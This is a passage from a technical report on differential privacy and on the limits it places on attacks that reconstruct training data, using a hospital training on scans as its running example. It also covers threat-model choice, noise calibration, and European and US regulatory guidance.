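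These results weaken the case for a very large ε. The medical study's lowest noise levels for the skin photographs and the liver scans are well inside the range where the diffusion model returned close copies, and the lowest for RadImageNet is just outside it. An operator who extracted the gradients efficiently and had a good generator of skin photographs could probably recover recognisable lesions at ε = 10⁹, where the study's own attack recovered nothing. Schwethelm and colleagues didn't test those datasets, so this is an inference from other images. At ε = 20, the noise for the skin photographs was σ = 0.40, which should hide an individual image from an operator with a single copy.

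These thresholds come from experiments, so a better generator could move them. Bourne and Allison calculate proven limits that take the prior into account. They divide the smallest error an attacker could achieve after watching the training by the error of the best guess from the prior alone. A ratio of 1 means that training revealed nothing useful. On celebrity faces, they calculate the ratio for both pixels and LPIPS. LPIPS compares the features a neural network detects in two images, which is closer to how people judge likeness. Their attacker knows the distribution of faces and every other training record, so the limits also cover an operator with a perfect face generator.

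### Recovery or invention?

A diffusion model always returns a convincing picture, even when the gradient contains almost no usable information. Unlike the hospital, the attacker can't compare the picture with the original. Schwethelm and colleagues suggest that the attacker generate several pictures from the same noisy copy and trust the features they share. In their tests, the average similarity among five such pictures was a good estimate of the similarity to the original. For one face, the gender stayed the same up to σ = 0.2 and the hair colour up to σ = 0.05.

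But the pictures can also agree because of the prior. If nearly every scan in the generator's training data shows a healthy liver, all five reconstructions may show one too, whatever the patient's scan looked like. So agreement is good evidence only for features that vary from person to person.

The comparison with fresh data that Cohen and colleagues proposed deals with this problem. They call their definition Narcissus resiliency, after the figure in Greek myth who fell in love with his own reflection, because the attacker competes against themselves. Let S be the real dataset, T a fresh dataset from the same source and z the attacker's guess after seeing the model trained on S. The training algorithm is resilient if, for every attacker,

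Pr(z matches S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(z matches T) + δ.

Suppose an attacker's reconstruction matches a scan in the hospital's training set 30% of the time. If it would match a scan from a fresh set of patients just as often, the attacker has only produced a typical liver scan. If it would match a scan from the fresh set only 1% of the time, the attack has found something specific to the training patients. With δ = 0, that result rules out any ε below 3.4. An auditor could approximate the fresh set with scans that the hospital left out of training.

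Cohen and colleagues first considered a simpler rule, which counts a match only if the guess would rarely match fresh data. This rule needs a cut-off for "rarely", which is hard to choose. If the attacker is guessing one bit of a random string, every guess matches fresh data half the time, so with a cut-off below 50% every algorithm would count as safe. For photographs, with a cut-off above 50%, some famous pictures would count as successful reconstructions. Comparing the two probabilities needs no cut-off.

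The fresh-data test still assumes that everyone agrees on what the source is. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which reconstruction depends mostly on what the attacker knows about the source. Each record is a string of random bits, and the curator publishes only whether the two bits in each pair are the same or different. For the record 0111, the curator publishes "different, same", which also fits 0100, 1011 and 1000. Each bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so nobody can reconstruct the record from the release.

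Now suppose the records have 200 bits and the attacker has a list of a billion strings that includes the real ones. A random string has about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of fitting a given set of 100 published comparisons, so the attacker can pick out every real record. It is debatable whether the attacker extracted the records from the release or already had them in the list.

Kaplan and colleagues argue that an attack counts as reconstruction only if the attacker knew little about the record beforehand. They extend Narcissus resiliency to an attacker who is unsure even which source the data came from, by treating the source as a random draw from several possibilities. Prior knowledge matters when the attacker uses a diffusion model, because these models can memorise images. If the operator's generator had trained on the target scan, the noisy gradient might only help him select an image it had already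 memorised.

They also stress that their definition does not protect privacy in general. A release passes if nobody can reconstruct a large part of a person's record, even if it reveals sensitive facts about them. If an attack reveals that a patient has cancer, it may matter very little to them whether the attacker recovered the scan or only selected it from a list.

### From prior odds to the chance of success

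A hospital that wants a guarantee can calculate how much any attacker with a given prior could gain. Suppose a guess has probability p of being right before the attacker sees the model. By Bayes' rule, seeing the model multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by how much likelier that model is if the guess is right than if it is wrong. Differential privacy with δ = 0 limits this factor to e^ε. Converting the odds back to a probability gives Swanberg and colleagues' ceiling, now with p in place of κ,

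e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p).

At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981. For an attacker with p = 0.5, as in a membership test, the ceiling is 99.97%. For an attacker with p = 0.000001, it is 0.30%. The same guarantee is nearly useless against the first attacker and fairly strong against the second, even though the second attacker's chances may have grown almost 3,000-fold. The second attacker's ceiling would reach 50% at an ε of about 13.8.

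The formula can't be improved without further assumptions. Swanberg and colleagues show that when the possible values are about equally likely, an attacker can reach its limit exactly against randomised response, which reports each person's true value with some probability and a random one otherwise. DP-SGD has δ above zero, which adds at most n · δ to the limit for n people, or about 0.13 percentage points for 131 patients at δ = 10⁻⁵.

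### Passwords and names

Swanberg and colleagues applied their limits to three kinds of secret that a language model might leak. The first was a random nine-digit number. The second was a nine-digit password, where they assumed that a few choices are extremely popular (people have used "123456789" about 43 million times). The third was a person's name in an Enron email, where the surrounding text makes some names more likely than others. They estimated those probabilities with GPT-2, an older language model.

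They then calculated the ε that would keep the attacker's advantage over the baseline to at most 5% for the easiest secret of each kind. The table's baselines for the name and the password are back-calculated from the published ε values.

| Secret | Baseline for the likeliest value | ε needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random nine-digit number | One in a billion | 17.8 |
| Name in an email | About 0.5% | 2.37 |
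| Nine-digit password | About 18% | 0.25 |

Many audits plant random numbers as canaries, which may make an ε of 10 look safe for real secrets. At ε = 10, the attacker's advantage against a random number is negligible, but the limit on that advantage is close to 1 for the most likely name or password. The risk also varies between people. At ε = 1, the limit is 0.24 for the most popular password and far below 0.05 for a typical one. The ε of 0.25 depends heavily on the assumed popularity of a single password, so it is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

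To test the limits, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 with DP-SGD on 100 canaries. Each contained one of ten possible secrets, with probabilities scaled down from the three cases above. The attacker knew these probabilities. At ε = 1 and ε = 100, the attack did about as well as the best possible attack on an idealised version of the problem, but at ε = 10 it did much worse. The attacker saw only the final weights, whereas the limit covers everything that leaks during training, including secrets the model learned early and later forgot.

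Even the best possible attack fell short of the limit for passwords and names, though it came close for random secrets.

### One limit for several attacks

For DP-SGD, a hospital can often get a lower limit on an attacker's success from Kulynych and colleagues' 1 − f(κ) than from a single ε. The limit covers reconstruction, attribute inference and singling out, in which the attacker finds a description that fits exactly one person. In one test, Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to judge whether a text was positive or negative, and allowed an attacker to gain at most 15 percentage points over any baseline. Their calculation met this target with about 20% less noise than an older method, and using less noise raised accuracy from 52%, barely better than guessing, to 70%. Both calculations assumed an equally strong attacker, so the gain came entirely from more precise mathematics.

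Fixing the baseline can reduce the estimated risk much further. For the state-level US census data, the attacker's largest possible gain across all baselines is 52 percentage points. Kulynych and colleagues report that the gain is below 0.001 points for a disease affecting one person in 10,000. That figure looks too low, because a Gaussian trade-off function with the same 52-point maximum would allow a gain of about one point, which would still make the attacker 100 times as likely to be right.

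These limits assume that the attacker has every other record. The clinic researcher has none of them, but the proven limit for an attacker like her is no lower. Cummings and colleagues analysed an attacker who knows only the distribution from which the records come. They proved that, for a patient chosen at random, success is at most e^ε · κ, which is the same as Balle and colleagues' limit for an attacker who has all the other records. *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that Kulynych and colleagues' limit also applies to an attacker who sees only the output, but does not lower it.

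If matching anyone in the dataset counts as success, Cummings and colleagues' limit rises to n · e^ε · κ, because a single guess has n chances to be right. For example, if a record has a 1/131 chance of describing any given patient, an attacker who guesses that record will match at least one of 131 patients about 63% of the time without looking at the model. A headline that someone "reconstructed a patient's record" means little without this baseline.

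Protection against an attacker who knows only the distribution is also weaker in principle. Cummings and colleagues describe an algorithm that publishes a patient's record if all the other records consist of zeros, and otherwise publishes nothing. Random data almost never meet this condition, so the algorithm looks safe on average. But someone who could fill the rest of the dataset with zeros would recover the patient's record every time, so differential privacy rules out such an algorithm.

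A real reduction for attackers who don't have the other records would need new proofs. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* leaves this as an open problem and notes that when several records are unknown, the weights of a linear model generally don't determine any one of them. In Balle and colleagues' attack on a fitted line, for example, the attacker could calculate one missing patient's record exactly, but two missing patients would leave more unknowns than equations.

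### When the assumptions fail

Swanberg and colleagues' limits require independent records, and repeated scans of one patient are not independent. Suppose the hospital treats three near-identical scans of one patient as three records, with ε = 1 for each. For a baseline of 10%, the formula gives a ceiling of 23%. But replacing the patient changes all three scans, so the odds can grow by a factor of e³ instead of e, and the true ceiling is 69%. Cummings and colleagues' proofs also require records drawn independently from one distribution.

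Kulynych and colleagues' limit assumes the attacker knows the other records, so κ has to account for whatever those records reveal about the target. If a patient's identical twin is in the dataset, an attacker who has the twin's record can already guess an inherited condition almost perfectly. A baseline taken from the general population would make the limit far too low.

An attack usually gets worse if the attacker is wrong about what scans look like, as the experiments with mismatched diffusion models showed. But if the hospital underestimates what the attacker knows, its guarantee is wrong. At ε = 8, a hospital that assumes p = 0.000001 would report a ceiling of 0.30%, but the ceiling is 97% if the attacker has already narrowed the possibilities to a hundred.

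An attacker who already knows more about the target may learn less from the model. Margaryan and Gupta consider an attacker who knows that the target is close to a particular record, such as a patient's scan from last year. The remaining possibilities then have similar effects on the output, so the noise hides the differences between them more easily. If those differences are at most a quarter as large as the noise, an attacker with ten equally likely candidates can succeed at most 15% of the time, compared with 39% if the differences are as large as the noise. This limit applies only if the target is close to the known record. If the patient has developed a large tumour since last year, the new scan may lie outside the range that the hospital assumed.

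## Which threat model fits which situation?

The hospital has to decide what to assume about an attacker before it trains a model, usually without knowing who will attack or when. Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Differential Privacy*, advise organisations planning to deploy differential privacy to first settle whether to trust a central server, how strong an attacker could be and which data need protection. For reconstruction attacks, it helps to split these three matters into five questions.

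### Five questions, in order

The hospital should first ask whether membership itself is sensitive, as it is in a register of patients with a rare disease. An attacker who has a patient's record and wants to know whether it is in the register can guess correctly half the time by chance. Limiting that attacker to 60% accuracy over 100 full-batch steps requires σ of about 20. If the dataset covers everyone the hospital has ever scanned, membership reveals little and reconstruction may be the only worry. Limiting an attacker with 10,000 candidate scans to a 1% success rate requires σ of only about 7.

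The next question is who will see the gradients, the finished weights or the model's answers. The list should include people the hospital never meant to give access to. Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues mention insiders, as well as governments that demand data or force an organisation to install new technical measures.

Some of these people may also be able to change the network, the batch size or the training code, so the hospital needs to know who would notice a change. If nobody independent checks, it should assume a trusted but active attacker. If the hospitals run fixed code that someone has reviewed, it may be fair to assume a passive server.

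The fourth and hardest question is whether the attacker could, now or later, hold the target record, a shortlist that includes it, or similar data. Public statistics also count as attacker knowledge. Before Israel's Ministry of Health released its artificial birth records, official bodies had already published exact totals for every column and some pairs of columns, though in less detail. Cummings and colleagues therefore assumed that even the curious neighbour in their analysis knew these totals.

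Finally, can the hospital withdraw what it has released? It can switch off an interface, but it can't recall a model file or a gradient. If the release is permanent, the answer to the fourth question must stay true for as long as the scans are sensitive, which may be the rest of a patient's life.

### Four situations

The table applies these questions to four common situations.

| Situation | Attacker to assume | Number to report | Event that would make the assumption false |
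|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying a DP-SGD implementation | Worst-case attacker who sees every step and can insert canaries | Measured lower bound on ε, next to the proven upper bound | Someone changes the code after the audit |
| Publishing a model trained on one hospital's closed records | Outsider who has the weights and similar scans | Reconstruction ceilings for a long and a short list of candidates | Someone leaks part of the scan archive |
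| Joining a consortium with an unchecked coordinator | Trusted but active attacker without the scans | ε from the noise each hospital adds itself, with the ceiling at a stated baseline | The coordinator obtains a shortlist of scans |
| Offering a model only through an interface | Outsider with a limited number of queries | Share of records extracted within that limit, and the ceiling if the weights were public | Someone copies the weights or evades the limit |

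The worst-case attacker is the right choice for certification because a weak attack could miss a bug. The audited code may not be the code in use, so the certificate should name the software version, along with δ, the confidence level and what counts as one record.

For the published model, reporting two ceilings is more informative than reporting one. Suppose the hospital trains for 100 full-batch steps at σ = 10, which gives the same protection as one step at σ = 1. The ceiling is 0.33% for an attacker with 10,000 candidates and 38.9% for one with ten. The clinic researcher has no candidate list today, so 0.33% is already a cautious figure for her. The 38.9% ceiling would apply if a leak from the archive let an attacker narrow the candidates to ten.

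Both figures assume one scan per patient. If a patient contributed three similar scans, their combined effect on the gradient can be three times as large. The ceilings then rise to about 24% for 10,000 candidate patients and 96% for ten.

A consortium has to say which attacker its ε protects patients against. Cyffers (2025) points out in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* that if n participants each add the same amount of noise, a guarantee of ε against the server corresponds to roughly ε/√n against people who see only the combined result. With 16 hospitals, an ε of 8 against the coordinator would become about 2 against the clinic researcher. Reporting only the 2 would hide the weaker protection against the coordinator. If the hospitals add no noise themselves, they should assume that the coordinator can recover some scans exactly.

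The hospitals should also publish σ and the number of times training uses each scan, since the coordinator may be able to average the noisy copies. A software update that added the noise at the server instead of at the hospitals would remove the hospitals' protection against the coordinator, even if the published ε for the final model stayed the same.

An interface gives the hospital more control, because the hospital can limit queries and shut the service down. But a single attacker with many accounts can get round a per-account limit, and the hospital can't take back answers it has already given. The extraction rate should come with the date and the names of the attacks, since a better method may appear.

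### Does the worst case demand too much noise?

Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, suggest that the worst-case guarantee may be "overkill". Their attacker knows that a random half of a known pool of people is in the dataset, but not which half. They analysed the exponential mechanism, a differentially private way to choose one option from a fixed list. For certain populations, a worst-case ε of 7.5 corresponded to an ε of only 0.1 against this attacker. An ε of 7.5 lets a worst-case attacker guess membership correctly more than 99.9% of the time, whereas 0.1 limits the weaker attacker to 52.5%.

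The 75-fold reduction depends on the population and doesn't carry over to reconstruction from DP-SGD. But excessive noise can also harm patients. At ε = 1, the medical study's skin classifier was only a little better than guessing, and a patient whose dangerous lesion is missed is harmed more certainly than one whose photograph an attacker might recover.

The opposing view is that nobody can predict what an attacker will know. Cyffers cites Netflix's release of film ratings without customers' names. Researchers matched some of the ratings to public profiles on the Internet Movie Database, which revealed those people's full Netflix viewing histories. A threat model limited to Netflix's own data would have missed this attack. Similarly, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the Massachusetts governor's health record in a supposedly anonymous release of medical data, after he had claimed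 that the release posed no danger to privacy.

The case for assuming a worst-case attacker is strongest when the weights are published, because a hospital that adds too little noise can't repair the copies that other people already hold. If it adds too much, it can later train a more accurate model and accept the combined risk of both releases. Assuming a weaker attacker is easier to justify for a model that stays inside the hospital, especially when the dataset is small and noise would make the diagnoses too inaccurate to use.

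Kaissis, Ziller and their colleagues recommend reporting both risks, which avoids some of the conflict. Cummings and colleagues argue that the designers of the Israeli release could have tested the attacks available to the health organisation, the baby shops and the neighbour, and then used the results to explain ε = 9.98 to the people concerned.

They also fit this into a standard NIST method for assessing security risks, which combines the harm an event would cause with its likelihood. The attacks help estimate the likelihood, and choosing ε becomes much like adjusting any other security control. But a hospital that reports two risk estimates still has to choose one noise level. Readers may also remember only the smaller estimate, so the hospital should state beside it what event would invalidate it.

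### Choosing noise from the attack risk

Developers can avoid some of the accuracy loss from defending against a worst-case attacker without assuming a weaker one. They usually choose an ε between 2 and 10, calculate the noise, and then convert ε into a risk of attack. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) starts from the risk instead. The developer sets the highest true-positive rate they will accept for an attack at a given false-positive rate, and a program searches for the smallest noise level σ that meets the target. For 10,000 steps of DP-SGD, the search takes about a minute on an ordinary computer.

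Suppose the hospital wants to limit an attacker with ten candidates to a 20% success rate over 100 full-batch steps. The baseline is 10%, so e^ε can be at most about 2, and ε at most about 0.69. At δ = 10⁻⁵, this requires a σ of about 52. With the trade-off function, as before, a σ of 22.7 is enough for the same limit.

In simulations of DP-SGD, Kulynych and colleagues cut the noise by up to half, and a GPT-2 classifier like the one in their 2025 test gained up to 18.3 percentage points in accuracy. A comparison that shows a large gain from a weaker threat model should therefore use their calibration method for both attackers. Otherwise, part of the gain may come from a better noise calculation rather than from the weaker threat model. The method also works for the relaxed attacker of Kaissis and colleagues, for whom developers previously had no efficient way to calculate the guarantee.

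Developers could instead limit the attacker's advantage, defined as the largest gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates. In one simulation this reduced the noise by a factor of up to 3.5, but it can leave patients less protected where false positives are rare. With a maximum advantage of 0.5, the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 10%, which determines the ceiling for ten candidates, could be about 30 percentage points higher than under the usual method, though the increase may be much smaller for Gaussian noise. To limit reconstruction, the hospital should set the false-positive rate equal to the baseline κ.

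Kulynych and colleagues keep the usual limit on δ for algorithms that can fail completely, such as one that occasionally publishes a record outright, but DP-SGD doesn't fail in this way.

### Is setting ε the real difficulty?

Cyffers argues that ε is hard to interpret because privacy risk is hard to estimate in any setting, and that other methods merely hide this difficulty. Complaints that nobody knows how to set ε may push organisations towards methods with no proven protection. Cyffers recommends that developers consider the order of magnitude of ε and look more closely at what the guarantee covers.

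A larger ε can be acceptable when there are many possible answers. Suppose a phone reports a person's favourite emoji but sometimes replaces it with a random one. With two emojis to choose from, an ε of 1.1 makes the report correct 75% of the time. With 3,790 emojis, the same ε makes the report wrong 99.92% of the time, and 75% accuracy requires an ε of about 9.3.

A privacy budget's scope can matter more than its value. According to Cyffers, Apple advertised a budget of 1 for its first deployment but allowed 16 for each day, and the daily amounts added up. No budget will help if a company trains a model to predict the same personal fact it has promised to protect, because an accurate model has to reveal that fact.

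Cyffers disagrees with Kulynych and colleagues about how much precision matters. Cyffers would use precise calculations internally but publish the result as ε and δ, accepting a slightly loose conversion to make comparison easy. The GPT-2 results suggest that this conversion can be harmful if developers also use it to choose the noise. It does less harm in a published summary, particularly if the developer also gives σ, the sampling rate and the number of steps, so that others can calculate the exact curve.

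For reconstruction, the evidence mostly supports Cyffers's emphasis on context. Changing the training settings at a fixed ε less than doubled the ceiling in Hayes and colleagues' tests, whereas shortening the list in the example of the published model raised it more than a hundredfold. For a hospital choosing between an ε of 4 and 5, the larger uncertainty is therefore who might have a shortlist.

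### "Reasonably likely" attackers in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to information about an identified or identifiable person. Its Recital 26 excludes anonymous information. To decide whether someone is identifiable, regulators consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the controller (the organisation responsible for the data, here the hospital) or another person.

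The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the application of the GDPR consistent across countries, explained how this test applies to trained models. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), regulators should accept a model as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data: that someone could extract their personal data from the model, and that someone could obtain it through queries, even by accident. They should judge each case on:

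- the training data, the model and the training procedure;
- the context in which the organisation releases or uses the model;
- the additional information that an attacker might have;
- the cost and time needed to obtain that information;
- the technology available now and how it is developing.

None of the medical study's three attackers matches this test. Its realistic attacker knows nothing about the content of the scans, whereas regulators have to consider both what people could find out elsewhere and the hospital itself, which holds the archive. But regulators can take cost and time into account, which the worst-case model leaves out.

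The requirement covers every person, so an average over patients, such as the one in reconstruction robustness, isn't enough. The hospital also can't look up a legally safe γ, because the EDPB gives no percentage for "insignificant". Kulynych and colleagues leave open whether common scientific thresholds, such as a 5% false-positive rate, are compatible with data-protection law.

The EDPB accepts that a model available only to employees may need different testing from a public one. But regulators should also consider direct access to the model and unintended disclosure of it, so a hospital that offers only an interface can't rely on query tests alone. Passing a test is evidence only of resistance to the attacks in that test, so the medical study's recovery rate of 0% would help to show that the model resists the one attack used, but it wouldn't establish that the model is anonymous.

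The hospital's documentation should ideally also include the threat model, the test results and an analysis of the model's theoretical resistance. If regulators can't confirm that the protection is effective, they may conclude that the hospital has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. A model that isn't anonymous can still be legal, but its use has to comply with the GDPR.

The European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data in November 2025. In *Digital rulebook*, a press release of 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced that the member states had agreed their position on simplifying the rules. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that they want to keep the existing definition. That definition still applied in late October 2026, because negotiations on the final text could not begin until the European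 Parliament had settled its own position.

The EDPB was also consulting on a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), with comments open until 30 October. Chatzitheodorou, in *It's all 'relative'*, explains that under the draft, the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use. If regulators applied this to models, the hospital's network might be anonymous for the clinic researcher but not for the hospital. A leak of the archive could then change the model's legal status for her as well as its technical risk. Chatzitheodorou adds that relatives' genetic information can help to identify someone in a dataset even if no relative receives the data.

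### NIST's guidance

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is advice from the US agency NIST for people who have to judge such guarantees. It arranges the factors to consider in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describes common mistakes in turning the mathematics into working systems. One example is a vendor who promises that its software will make it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. Differential privacy can't support that promise, because it doesn't reduce every attacker's chance to zero. A hospital should ask the vendor which attacker the guarantee covers, whether it protects a single scan or all of a patient's data, and who sees the data before the software adds the noise.
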